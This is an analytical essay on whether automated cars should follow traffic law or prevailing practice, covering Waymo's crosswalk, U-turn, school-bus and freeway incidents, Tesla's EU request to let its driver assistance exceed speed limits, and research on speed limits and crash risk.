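A serious safety argument supports Waymo's remark about adjacent cars, although Slashdot's account doesn't show Waymo making that argument. On a road with two lanes going the same way, a robotaxi might stop in the lane nearer the kerb, and a pedestrian might start to cross in response. The stopped car can hide the pedestrian from a driver approaching in the second lane, who doesn't slow down and hits them. Traffic engineers call this a multiple-threat crash.

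A leaflet from the City of Fairfield, California, cites a 1970s San Diego study that found about six times as many pedestrian collisions in marked crosswalks as in unmarked ones, particularly on wide streets. After adjusting for how many people used each kind, the study found about twice as many. A University of North Carolina study for the Federal Highway Administration later confirmed many of the findings. In that study, about 18% of the pedestrian crashes in marked crosswalks were multiple-threat crashes, compared with none in unmarked crosswalks.

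A robotaxi that always stops can endanger a pedestrian when the car in the next lane keeps moving. Suppose the human driver in that lane yields 30% of the time. If the robotaxi always stops, both cars stop in 30% of encounters, and in the other 70% the pedestrian faces one stopped car and one moving car. A robotaxi that copies its neighbour avoids this danger because it stops only when the neighbour does, but then the pedestrian can't cross in the 70% of encounters where neither car stops.

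Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies the safety of automated vehicles, disputed the assumption that the neighbour's behaviour is fixed. He suggested that Waymo's cars could stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the road surface in a marked crosswalk, which he said "might" encourage other drivers to do the same, though he offered no measurement. If, for example, a conspicuous stop persuaded half of the drivers who would otherwise have carried on, both cars would stop in 65% of encounters, and the trap would arise in the other 35%. Waymo's cars film their surroundings, so the company is unusually well placed to measure how often a stop persuades the next driver and how often a pedestrian walks on without checking the second lane.

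California law supports Koopman's view here. Section 21951 of the Vehicle Code forbids a driver to overtake a car that has stopped at a crosswalk to let someone cross. The legislature thus addressed the trap by restricting the second driver, and left the first driver's duty to yield intact. The second driver may still ignore this rule, but the robotaxi can help by stopping several metres short of the crosswalk, so that the pedestrian and the second driver can see each other.

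The argument also covers fewer cases than Waymo would need. It doesn't apply on a road with one lane each way, or when the next lane is empty. Fowler found that the cars stopped only sometimes even in light traffic, so the risk from cars in the second lane probably doesn't explain everything he saw. If both cars are Waymos and each waits for the other to yield, neither may ever stop, although one software change could make both stop every time. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Waymo plans to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. As its share of traffic grows, Waymo will control more of the other cars, so it will be less able to treat their behaviour as a given.

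### "Confidently assertive"

During 2025, San Francisco residents began to notice that Waymos were driving less timidly. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in such a busy city because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One resident, Marc Schreiber, was in a crosswalk when a Waymo started to accelerate right after he had cleared its front.

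Waymo therefore wanted its cars to drive assertively, whatever method it used to achieve this. Bindley's description of the cars mimicking Uber drivers is a comparison, and her article has no information about training data.

Ludwick defended some departures from the rules by arguing that rules can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but shouldn't obstruct traffic either, so when a delivery truck blocks the lane, human drivers go around it, and Waymos now do too. That argument is reasonable for the truck, but it doesn't justify failing to yield at Fowler's crossing, because no traffic rule requires a car to drive past someone standing in the crosswalk.

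Waymo does not follow prevailing practice everywhere. By its own account, it lets nearby traffic influence its cars at crosswalks but designs them to come to a full stop at stop signs, as the written rule requires, although one resident passed on a friend's account of a Waymo making a rolling stop. Someone has to make that choice for each rule, and outsiders mostly learn of it when a car does something odd.

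In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made a U-turn in front of them, beside a sign prohibiting it. They turned on their lights, the car pulled over, and a remote operator apologised through a speaker. The officers wrote no ticket because the law then gave them no way to cite a car without a driver. Claims Journal's *California Police Pulled Over A Waymo for An Illegal U-Turn* (2025) reported that the department said its citation books had no box for "robot". Officers told Waymo about what they called a "glitch" and hoped that reprogramming would prevent more of them.

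### School buses and building sites

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The Truth About Cars' *California to Start Ticketing Driverless Cars* mentions complaints from several states that Waymos had driven past such buses. In Austin, Texas, the school district reported 19 illegal passes in autumn 2025, at least five of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars for another software change.

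Human drivers pass stopped buses illegally too, but Waymo treated its cars' illegal passes as a fault to correct. The recall shows that a company can in principle correct every car in its fleet with one update, an advantage over human drivers. But Waymo's updates before the recall show that the correction may not work.

Waymo's problems with construction zones lasted longer. Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) reported a recall in June 2026 after cars drove past ramp closures into construction zones. Waymo later resumed its freeway service. On 5 November, three Waymos entered the same active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Effective 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless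 cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. But when three cars running the same software enter one closure, a common cause is the natural first guess, whereas three human drivers may have made separate mistakes or followed each other.

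### Who answers for the fleet

A human driver in California who fails to yield risks a ticket, but a robotaxi that did the same faced no comparable penalty until 1 July 2026, when officers gained the power to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can leave the notice in the car, where the registration papers are, and the manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours. The limit is 24 hours if the officer judged the driving dangerous and asked for priority review. A manufacturer that doesn't report a notice can lose its permit.

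Maxwell reports that the notices cover failure to yield to a pedestrian, among other violations. After an officer issues one, the DMV investigates and decides what, if anything, the company must fix. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the department as saying that it may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that can't make the required fixes. As of early December 2026, there seemed to be no public count of notices and no news report of one issued for a crosswalk violation.

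Waymo's parking record suggests that small fines put little pressure on a company. Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025, and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026. The rate rose from about 80 a week in 2025 to about 145 a week in 2026, although the fleet was growing too. The average fine since January 2025 was about $115, which a company of Waymo's size can treat as a running cost. California has still chosen penalties for at least one kind of misconduct. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports a rule against blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

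Addressing the notice to the company makes sense, because the company chose how the cars drive. The passenger can't make the car yield, and the operator in San Bruno didn't decide on the U-turn. The weakness is that a notice concerns one car on one occasion. If a Waymo drives past a pedestrian, the company can reply that the pedestrian was standing still and the car in the next lane was moving. Each reply may be reasonable on its own, even if the cars drive past seven in ten careful pedestrians.

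The habit won't show up in crash figures either. Waymo told Bindley that, compared with human drivers, its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse. That is a good reason to want more Waymos. But crash data doesn't include pedestrians who wait for a robotaxi to pass, and Fowler knew of no Waymo that had hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk.

The DMV would need to know how often Waymo's cars yield to judge their habits. It could require Waymo to report this rate for particular crosswalks, along with what each car detected and predicted when it didn't yield. The DMV has already asked for something similar on freeways. Before its cars may return to them, Waymo must prove that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

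## Speeding: Europe's dispute over Tesla's driver assistance

Outsiders don't know how much the surrounding traffic affects whether a Waymo stops at a crosswalk. Tesla has been more open about speed. To sell its driver assistance across the European Union, it asked regulators in writing to let its cars exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic is going faster. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December 2026.

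The system is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a later version of the software that rolled through American stop signs until the 2022 recall. It relies on eight cameras. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla changed the system's European name to Tesla Assisted Driving in autumn 2026, after regulators objected to the old one.

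### An exemption for a car that imitates people

Driver assistance in the EU has to comply with UN Regulation No. 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. Tesla's FSD doesn't fully comply, so the company applied for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which allows exemptions for new technology. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), by two officials at the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, sets out the conditions. The manufacturer must explain why its technology conflicts with the rules and show, with test results, that the technology provides "at least an equivalent level of safety" to the requirements it doesn't meet.

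RDW tested FSD on its track and on public roads for more than a year and a half, and concluded that the system contributes positively to road safety if drivers use it correctly. On 10 April 2026 it granted a provisional approval valid in the Netherlands. Other member states can recognise the Dutch approval while they wait for an EU-wide decision, according to Finland's transport and communications agency (Traficom, 2026). Member states vote on that decision in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, under the European Commission. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* says approval requires the support of at least 15 countries that together have at least 65% of the EU's population.

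Tesla published its evidence in its online dashboard, *Article 39*. Tesla says there that the core of FSD is a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", and that a good grasp of traffic rules emerges from this learning. The network chooses a path by weighing probabilities, which Tesla considers incompatible with regulations made of fixed rules. Gouweleeuw and Mostert partly agree, writing that an end-to-end model sometimes can't practically be held to specific limits.

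That is plausible for some requirements. Tesla also wants an exemption from a limit on sideways acceleration in bends, and it may be hard to guarantee that every path a network could produce stays within that limit. But a speed limit is easier to enforce from outside the network. FSD already has a maximum speed that its software can raise or lower, and engineers can hold the car to 50 km/h without understanding how a network arrived at 58. Tesla therefore needs another reason for exceeding the limit, and the reasons it gives concern the surrounding traffic.

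### Two ways to exceed the limit

FSD works out the speed limit from its cameras and map data. In the United States, drivers can choose modes such as Sloth, Hurry and Mad Max. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Tesla doesn't offer these modes in Europe and instead provides two functions, Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed.

Speed Offset lets the driver choose a margin above the detected limit. Until November 2026, the margin could be up to 50%, which allowed 45 km/h in a 30 zone and 75 km/h in a 50 zone. The offset raises only the car's maximum speed. Traficom points out that the car keeps adapting its speed to the situation instead of holding it constant, as cruise control would. On Finnish motorways, the car could not exceed the national maximum of 120 km/h.

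With Contextual Max Speed, the car itself sets a higher maximum speed. Tesla's fifth exemption request covers this function and would let FSD drive at an appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". Traficom describes the function more narrowly, as a way of adapting to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate.

The two descriptions cover different cases. Suppose FSD detects a limit of 50 km/h and joins traffic moving at 68. Tesla's wording would allow this whether the real limit is 70 or 50. If it is 70, matching traffic corrects the car's error and the car is driving lawfully, but if it is 50, the car is speeding by 18 km/h because everyone else is.

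A driver who sets an offset has decided to speed, or at least to be able to, whereas Contextual Max Speed leaves that decision to the car, which bases it on prevailing practice. Oddly, none of Tesla's five requests mentions the offset. Four of them concern hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, on highways and on other roads; manoeuvres while the driver seems inattentive; and cornering.

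### Tesla's reasons

Traficom says that Tesla and the authorities that assessed the offset give two reasons for it. The first is that FSD sometimes gets the speed limit wrong and, without the offset, would drive too slowly for the road. The second is that a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic where other drivers ignore it.

The first reason is strong when the error is large. If FSD wrongly detects a 50 km/h limit on a road where traffic lawfully does 90, and slows to 50, the driver behind closes at 40 km/h and covers a gap of 55 metres in five seconds. Making the car hold 50 there would be foolish, because the limit doesn't exist. The second reason depends on whether matching the speed of traffic reduces crashes, which researchers have argued about since long before cars could steer themselves.

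For FSD as a whole, Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile in North America, depending on the type of road, than for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. It acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, all of which may affect when people switch FSD on. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* quotes Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council, a watchdog group, who suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for independent checking.

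In Europe, Tesla's engineering fleet drove about 1 million miles on FSD without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system. The fleet's trained operators also drove about 2 million miles by hand without a collision, so these records can't show that FSD is safer than a trained driver.

None of these totals isolates the effect of speed. FSD never gets tired and can react quickly, which may prevent many crashes. Even if its safety record is better than that of human drivers, the record could improve further if FSD kept to the speed limit.

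### What 708 samples show

Tesla's specific evidence for the fifth request is Study 8, an analysis of 708 randomly selected moments of driving by its European engineering fleet. In each one, the contextual function had raised the car's maximum speed above the detected limit, and the car was driving above that limit. Each time, the car was on a city street or a controlled-access road, such as a motorway, and FSD had detected at least one other vehicle, ahead or behind, travelling in the same direction.

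Tesla compared the car's speed with the median speed of the surrounding vehicles and with the speed of the fastest one. It excluded samples in which the car or the median vehicle was travelling at less than 25 km/h, which left 680. In 668 of these (98%), the Tesla was at or below the median speed. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle.

In Study 8, the car was almost never faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. A typical driver is faster than the median about half the time, so the car must be one of the slower vehicles on the road. That should reassure any regulators who feared that the function would send Teslas weaving past everyone else.

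Some of the result follows from the study's design, though. A sample needed only one other vehicle to count. If that vehicle was directly ahead, the Tesla could not drive faster than it for long without hitting or overtaking it. With only one other vehicle, the median and fastest speeds of the surrounding traffic are also the same.

The larger problem is that "no faster than its neighbours" measures conformity with surrounding traffic. If three cars were doing 48, 50 and 55 km/h on a street outside a school with a limit of 30, a Tesla doing 49 would pass both of Study 8's comparisons, although its braking distance would be about 2.7 times what it is at 30. The study uses the detected limit to select samples but not to score them, so a car that is 3 km/h over and one that is 25 over get the same result. A sample must also include another vehicle, but it need not include a pedestrian or cyclist,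 the people most at risk from a faster car.

Article 39 instead requires Tesla to show that its car, with the exemption, is at least as safe as a car that meets the requirement. A suitable test would send the same cars along the same roads with the function on and then off, and count near misses, hard braking and risky overtaking by other drivers. Perhaps the cars that kept to the limit would do worse, as Tesla's argument about disrupted traffic implies. We can't tell from Study 8, because it compares speeding Teslas with the vehicles around them, most of which were going at least as fast.

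### When traffic can correct a speed limit

Tesla concludes from Study 8 that the contextual function corrects for wrongly detected limits, but the study doesn't report how many of the 708 limits were wrong. Without that number, it's impossible to tell how often the car was correcting a mistake rather than joining other drivers in breaking the law.

The speed of traffic does carry some information about the limit. How much depends on the compliance rate, as it did for the observer at the stop sign. Take an invented case in which FSD detects a limit of 50 km/h and the traffic is doing about 70. Suppose that on 5% of the roads where FSD detects 50, the limit is really 70. Suppose also that traffic moves at about 70 on 60% of the roads with a real limit of 70, and on 5% of the roads with a real limit of 50. Then:

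odds that the limit is really 70 = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.60 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.63

That is a probability of about 39%, so a car that speeds up to join the traffic is more likely to be breaking the law than correcting an error. If traffic did 70 on only 1% of the roads where the limit really is 50, the probability would rise to about 76%. The function is therefore best at correcting errors where people obey speed limits, and it mostly copies their speeding where they don't.

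Speeding by a smaller margin is even harder to interpret. So many British drivers break the 30 mph limit that traffic moving at 34 mph is very weak evidence about whether the posted limit is 30.

Both of Tesla's functions can also only raise the car's maximum speed, which helps when FSD detects a speed limit lower than the real one. If it detects a higher one, the offset lets the car exceed the real limit by even more, and slower traffic ahead may be the only thing that slows it down.

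### Sweden, the safety council and Finland

The Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the EU committee recommending a vote against FSD. In the letter, quoted by InsideEVs, it objected to "allowing automated systems to systematically exceed legal speed limits" and warned of damage both to the law and to the safety benefits expected from automation. A spokesperson quoted by GoAuto (2026) understood that Sweden's representative would vote in favour only if Tesla removed the speeding functions. But a separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, represents Sweden on the committee, and it said in June that it was still forming a position. According to Electrek, one of the agency's investigators wrote in April that he was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla allowed FSD to speed.

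Traficom compares these functions to cruise control, which drivers can already set above the limit and which nobody proposes to ban. The comparison works fairly well for the offset, where the driver also picks the figure, but badly for the contextual function, where the driver picks nothing. The Swedish objection is also about scale as much as about any one trip. When one driver decides to do 60 in a 50 zone, the next may decide differently, whereas a function that follows traffic behaves the same way in every car that uses it.

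Estonia had the same worry about speeding but approved FSD anyway. An Estonian transport official told Reuters, in the report Claims Journal carried, that the driver keeps ultimate responsibility under a supervised system. This makes the driver to blame for speeding but doesn't make speeding less likely, and it assumes the driver knows the limit.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wants member states to reject both functions. It published a position paper on them on 29 September 2026. In a press release the same day, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), it argued that the offset is unlawful as well as unwise. If ETSC is right, the offset's absence from Tesla's five requests matters a good deal, because an exemption from one rule can't excuse a breach of another.

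ETSC had already complained about the procedure. Its letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), asked for an open process, and its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objected that an unelected committee could decide behind closed doors. The complaint has some force because the vote concerns more than one company. Traficom explains that if the Commission authorises the exemption, it must then adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. After about two years, every manufacturer could use the technology. If the contextual function remains until then, cars from many makers could be basing their speed on each other's.

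Traficom doesn't dispute that FSD has safety benefits. It observed that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver and reacts faster in many situations. It had reservations about slippery roads, overtaking on bends, and the extra moment a driver needs to get both hands back on a moving wheel.

The Finnish agency, Traficom, accepted that a margin gives the driver useful flexibility when FSD misreads a limit, but noted that it also allows intentional speeding. Its senior specialist, Jukka Juhola, said that "speeding is very common in Finland" and that the agency therefore had to expect it to be common with FSD too. Traficom also doubted whether a deep-learning system would cope at unusually high speeds it had not trained for. As of June 2026, the agency had neither recognised the Dutch approval nor refused to.

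Juhola's remark seems to me the most useful in the dispute, because it describes the margin as something ordinary people will use in ordinary ways.

 

A margin meant for rare sign-reading errors is available on every trip, even when FSD reads the signs correctly.

### A test in Brussels

The general speed limit in Brussels is 30 km/h. According to the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* (2026), some major roads have limits of 50 or 70, and residential zones, where people walk and play in the street, have a limit of 20. Johanna.be, a Belgian non-profit, tested FSD in these slower streets and published the results on 24 September 2026.

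FSD exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h sections. johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) gives its average speed in those sections as 44 km/h, and higher where traffic flowed freely. Citing the World Health Organization, the group says that a pedestrian is nearly six times as likely to die when a car hits them at 44 km/h as at 30. In residential zones, FSD exceeded the limit in 42% of cases. It also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists in cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids it.

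The same car was generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way properly, but Johanna.be didn't think this made up for the speeding.

Tesla's own tests had much better results. On fixed routes through six other European cities, FSD passed 98.5% of 199 tests in "living streets", low-speed zones where pedestrians have priority. But FSD passed a test whenever the safety driver saw no need to take over. A safety driver may well let a car do 26 km/h in a 20 km/h zone, while Johanna.be would count that as speeding. Brussels may also be harder for FSD than the cities Tesla chose.

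Three things could have made the car speed, and they call for different remedies.

The best-supported explanation is that FSD had the wrong limit. In the great majority of the 30 km/h zones, it displayed an incorrect limit. Often it recognised the 30 km/h sign and then displayed a limit of 50. The cameras had read the sign correctly in those cases, so the fault must lie in a later step. Since FSD combines what it sees with map data, an old map may have overridden the sign. In Australia, FSD also had trouble with limits that apply only at certain times, such as those around schools, according to an account of 100 days with the system (University of Queensland, 2026).

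The driver's setting could also explain the speeding. A 50% offset in a 30 km/h zone allows 45 km/h, close to the average of 44 km/h that Johanna.be measured. But a car using an incorrect limit of 50 km/h could produce the same average with no offset, so the average isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The car may also have learned to speed from people. Tesla trains FSD partly on what it calls "golden manual" data, recordings of its trained operators driving by hand. If those operators, or the other drivers in the training data, usually drive at 44 on a wide street with a limit of 30, the network will tend to do the same whenever its ceiling allows it. The contextual function could produce the same speeding more directly, by raising the ceiling to match nearby traffic.

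These causes can also combine. FSD showed the wrong limit in most of the 30 km/h zones but exceeded 30 in only 55% of the sections, so it seems to have kept below 30 in some places where it registered the limit as 50. A wrong limit probably made much of the speeding possible, while traffic, street layout and learned habits determined how fast the car drove within that limit.

Johanna.be or a regulator could find the cause by driving the same streets again with the offset at zero and the contextual function off. If the screen shows 50 and the car does 44, the wrong limit has allowed the speeding. If the screen correctly shows 30 and the car still does 44, the network's learned behaviour is overriding its speed cap. If the speeding stops, one of the two functions was responsible, and restoring them one at a time would show which.

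The wrong display also weakens Estonia's argument, because a driver can't supervise a car's speed very well when the screen shows a limit 20 km/h too high. The driver can still read the signs, but if they have to check every sign against the screen, the system does little to help them obey the limit.

### From 50% to 10%

As a compromise, Germany's transport ministry announced on 6 October that it would support EU-wide approval with a speed offset of up to 10%, arguing that small excesses can sometimes smooth the flow of traffic (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). On 3 November, RDW approved a cut in the offset from 50% to 10%, which Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, says Tesla had requested.

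The new ceiling is 33 km/h in a 30 zone and 55 in a 50 zone. The Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (IT之家, 2026) adds that the offset returns to zero each time the car starts and that the other speed functions are off by default. A driver who wants to speed must now choose to do so on every trip. RDW approved further restrictions in mid-November, including a requirement to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, according to *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026).

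A margin of 10% is close to what British police already overlook. Regulators who accept it are in effect approving a product that can break the speed limit by a tolerated amount. That may be a sensible compromise, but the tolerance no longer depends on an officer's judgment. An officer who ignores a car doing 33 mph in a 30 mph zone can stop the next one if children are nearby, whereas the offset applies wherever the driver has left it on.

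The cut addresses only one of the possible causes of speeding in Brussels. If FSD registers a limit of 50 in a 30 zone, an offset of 10% lets it drive at 55, and an offset of zero still lets it drive at 50. The effect on the contextual function is less clear, because Afonso and San Vicente describe 10% as the most the car may exceed the limit, while IT之家 describes it as a cap on the offset. If the cap covers only the offset, a driver who switches the contextual function back on could still follow traffic at well more than 10% above the limit.

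Jakobi reported on 2 December that the Commission was preparing a draft decision for the committee and had written in a letter that further technical changes were necessary to remove safety concerns before any EU-wide approval. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November.

The expected date of the vote has moved several times. Johanna.be expected it on 6 October, and Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported in late November that the next meeting would be on 15 December. Faisal (2026) notes in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time. The committee had discussed Tesla's application at two earlier meetings without voting.

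Tesla's prospects have improved since the summer. By early December, twelve EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy. France had earlier questioned the 50% margin, but Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reported on 4 December that the country would vote in favour. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population, which makes the 65% threshold much easier to reach. If the committee approves the draft, Tesla can offer the system throughout the EU without further national decisions. If the draft fails, the existing national approvals lapse after six months.

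## Speed limits set by practice, and whether driving with the traffic is safer

Tesla wants its cars to exceed the speed limit when the traffic around them does. American engineers have long dealt with the same mismatch between law and practice by changing the limit. On many roads, they measure how fast people drive and set the limit close to that speed.

### The 85th-percentile method

The Institute of Transportation Engineers' guide *Setting Speed Limits* defines the 85th-percentile speed as the speed at or below which 85% of vehicles travel. Engineers measure it when no signal or slower car is holding drivers back, and typically set the limit at a nearby multiple of 5 mph. A Federal Highway Administration report describes this approach, with adjustments, as the predominant one in the United States. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Guidelines for Selecting Speed Limits* still treats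 it as good and typical practice. The rationale is that most drivers choose a sensible speed for the road, so only the fastest few should be over the limit.

Take a road with a 35 mph limit where drivers average 38 mph, with a standard deviation of 6. Speeds usually come close to a normal distribution, according to Elvik's *A comprehensive and unified framework for analysing the effects on injuries*, and 85% of a normal distribution lies below a point 1.04 standard deviations above the mean:

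85th-percentile speed = 38 + 1.04 × 6 ≈ 44 mph

When the engineers raise the limit to 45, the compliance rate goes from about 31% to about 88%, though nobody has changed speed. A car that copies the average driver was breaking the law the day before and is now well within the limit.

Engineers may measure the road again some years later. Suppose that drivers speed up by 0.4 mph for every 1 mph added to the limit:

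| Survey | Mean speed (mph) | 85th-percentile speed (mph) | Limit posted afterwards (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38 | 44 | 45 |
| Second | 42 | 48 | 50 |
| Third | 44 | 50 | 50 |

The limit has risen by 15 mph and the average speed by 6. Both stop rising because drivers speed up by only part of each increase in the limit. If they sped up by the full amount, both would keep rising.

Automated cars that obeyed the speed limit would lower the 85th-percentile speed, because the survey counts them too. If 40% of the cars in the first survey had held exactly 35 mph and the other drivers had driven as before, the 85th-percentile speed would have been 42 mph, and the engineers would have posted a limit of 40. Automated cars that matched the traffic would keep the 85th-percentile speed close to where human drivers had already set it.

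Federal guidance now gives practice less weight. In December 2023 the Federal Highway Administration published a new edition of its national manual on signs and signals, which Streetsblog California's *Feds, Advocates Talk About What's in the New MUTCD and What Isn't* (2023) described as downplaying the 85th-percentile rule. According to ITE's guide to the current revision, from December 2025, engineers should weigh six factors together, including roadside development, pedestrian and bicycle activity, crash history and the spread of speeds. The older advice to stay within 5 mph of the 85th percentile now applies only to freeways, expressways and rural highways, and only if the other factors give no reason to choose a different speed. *More states are moving away from the 85th percentile rule* (Murphy, 2025) mentions Ohio as one of those states.

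California addressed the upward creep in speed limits more directly with Assembly Bill 43, passed in 2021. The law lets a city keep or restore an earlier limit when a new survey supports a higher one, as long as no general traffic lanes have been added. It also allows a further 5 mph reduction on some streets with many serious crashes or many pedestrians or cyclists.

These changes complicate the advice to follow the sign. Some American limits are based largely on how fast drivers were already going, while others reflect an engineer's view of how fast they should go. The signs look the same, so an agent can't tell from the sign which kind of limit it is obeying.

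### Solomon's curve

If the limit stays well below the speed of traffic, a car that keeps to it will be among the slowest on the road. The best-known evidence that this is dangerous is a 1964 study by David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads, which covered 10,000 drivers on 600 miles of rural highway. Solomon compared the estimated speeds of cars that had crashed with speeds measured on the same roads. The crash rate followed a U-shaped curve, lowest near the average speed and rising on both sides, and slow drivers had a higher rate than fairly fast ones.

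According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998), the comparison was flawed because many of the slow cars that crashed were probably stopping, turning or pulling out. Solomon measured speeds away from junctions and driveways, where few cars were doing those things. A car hit while waiting to turn left is slow, but not because its driver chose to cruise at a low speed.

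A later study used trained investigators and sensors in the road. West and Dunn reported in 1971 that 44% of the crashes it covered involved turning vehicles. When those crashes were excluded, the risk was nearly the same for all cars within 15 mph of the average speed. Cars much further from the average speed, in either direction, still had about six times the average risk. That figure can't be very exact, because the study covered only 114 crashes.

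Solomon also relied on speeds estimated by police, drivers and witnesses, and errors in such estimates can produce a U-shaped curve by themselves. Suppose that on the earlier road, with a mean speed of 38 mph and a standard deviation of 6, a car's speed has no effect on its chance of crashing, but the estimates made after crashes are off by a standard deviation of 4 mph. Some cars that were doing 28 are then recorded at 20. Because far more cars do 28 than 20, these outnumber the cars that really were doing 20. The apparent crash risk is 3.3 times the true risk at both 20 and 56 mph.

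Studies that measured speed more carefully have mostly found little or no added risk on the slow side of the curve. Fildes and colleagues in Australia measured drivers' speeds unobtrusively, then asked them about past crashes, and found that crashes were more common among fast drivers but not among slow ones. Kloeden and colleagues reconstructed the speeds of more than 150 cars before injury crashes in Australian 60 km/h zones, where the median speed was also about 60. Risk was lowest near or below the median and rose steeply above it. Nearly a quarter of the cars in those crashes had been travelling faster than 72 km/h, compared with 2% of ordinary traffic. The European Commission's *Speed and accident risk* (2023) concludes that drivers who go much faster than others have a higher risk, but that this is not yet evident for slower drivers.

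### Hauer's count of overtakings

Ezra Hauer, a Canadian traffic engineer, supplied a reason why the U might be real. In 1971 he worked out how often a car passes others or has others pass it. For a car driving at speed v:

passes per hour = vehicles per mile × average of |V − v|

Here V is the speed of each other vehicle going the same way. The average gap between v and V is smallest when v is the median speed, so a car moving with the traffic passes and is passed least often. With 10 vehicles per mile on the road in the example, a car going 38 mph passes or is passed about 48 times an hour. At the old limit of 35 mph, that rises to about 54 times, and at 25 mph to about 131.

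Hauer used this to argue that campaigns against speeding should give due weight to the dangers of slow driving. He later criticized the evidence. Brenac, Perrin and colleagues (2015) cite his 2009 work among the sources suggesting that the early studies found a high risk at low speeds because of their methods.

The formula is sound, but most passes end without a crash, and a large share of crashes don't involve passing. According to the Federal Highway Administration's review, fewer than a third of American crashes in 1996, and only 5% of fatal ones, involved two or more vehicles going the same way. If the risk of such crashes rises in proportion to the number of passes, driving at 35 mph instead of 38 would increase it by 12%, which is equivalent to less than 4% of all crashes and about 0.6% of fatal ones. A car doing 25 would have a serious problem, and one joining a 75 mph freeway at 55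 might too.

### One car and everyone else

Solomon and Hauer asked what happens to one car that leaves the average. A regulator also has to ask what happens to the average. A common model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed, relates deaths to the mean speed of all the traffic on a road:

deaths after ÷ deaths before = (mean speed after ÷ mean speed before)⁴

If traffic speeds up by 5%, the ratio is 1.05⁴, or about 1.22, so about 22% more people die. The exponent is high because faster traffic crashes more often and each crash does more harm. According to the European Commission's text, the effect varies with the type of road and the initial speed.

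On the 38 mph road, lowering the mean speed to 35 would cut deaths by about 28%. If only one car in ten slowed from 38 to 35, the mean would fall by 0.3 mph and deaths by about 3%. Most of the people spared would be outside the slower cars, some of them on foot. A test like Tesla's Study 8, which compared its cars with their neighbours, therefore can't settle whether the function is safe. If the whole group speeds up together, more people die even though no car departs from the average speed.

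The model, whatever its exponent, cannot predict how other drivers will respond to a slow car. On a road with one lane each way, they may queue behind it, which lowers the mean speed further, or overtake into oncoming traffic.

### Law-abiding automated cars

In 2015 the car-parts maker Delphi sent a self-driving Audi from San Francisco to New York, obeying every traffic law on the way. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws*, the car kept to the limit even when that held up traffic, and other drivers made "all kinds of indecent hand gestures". Alain Kornhauser, a Princeton professor, objected that American traffic laws are understood to allow some leeway. If everyone knows that a driver can do 9 mph over a limit of 55, he asked, why not post 64? The 85th-percentile method does something similar, though if the posted limit were 64, drivers might start to treat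 73 as the real one.

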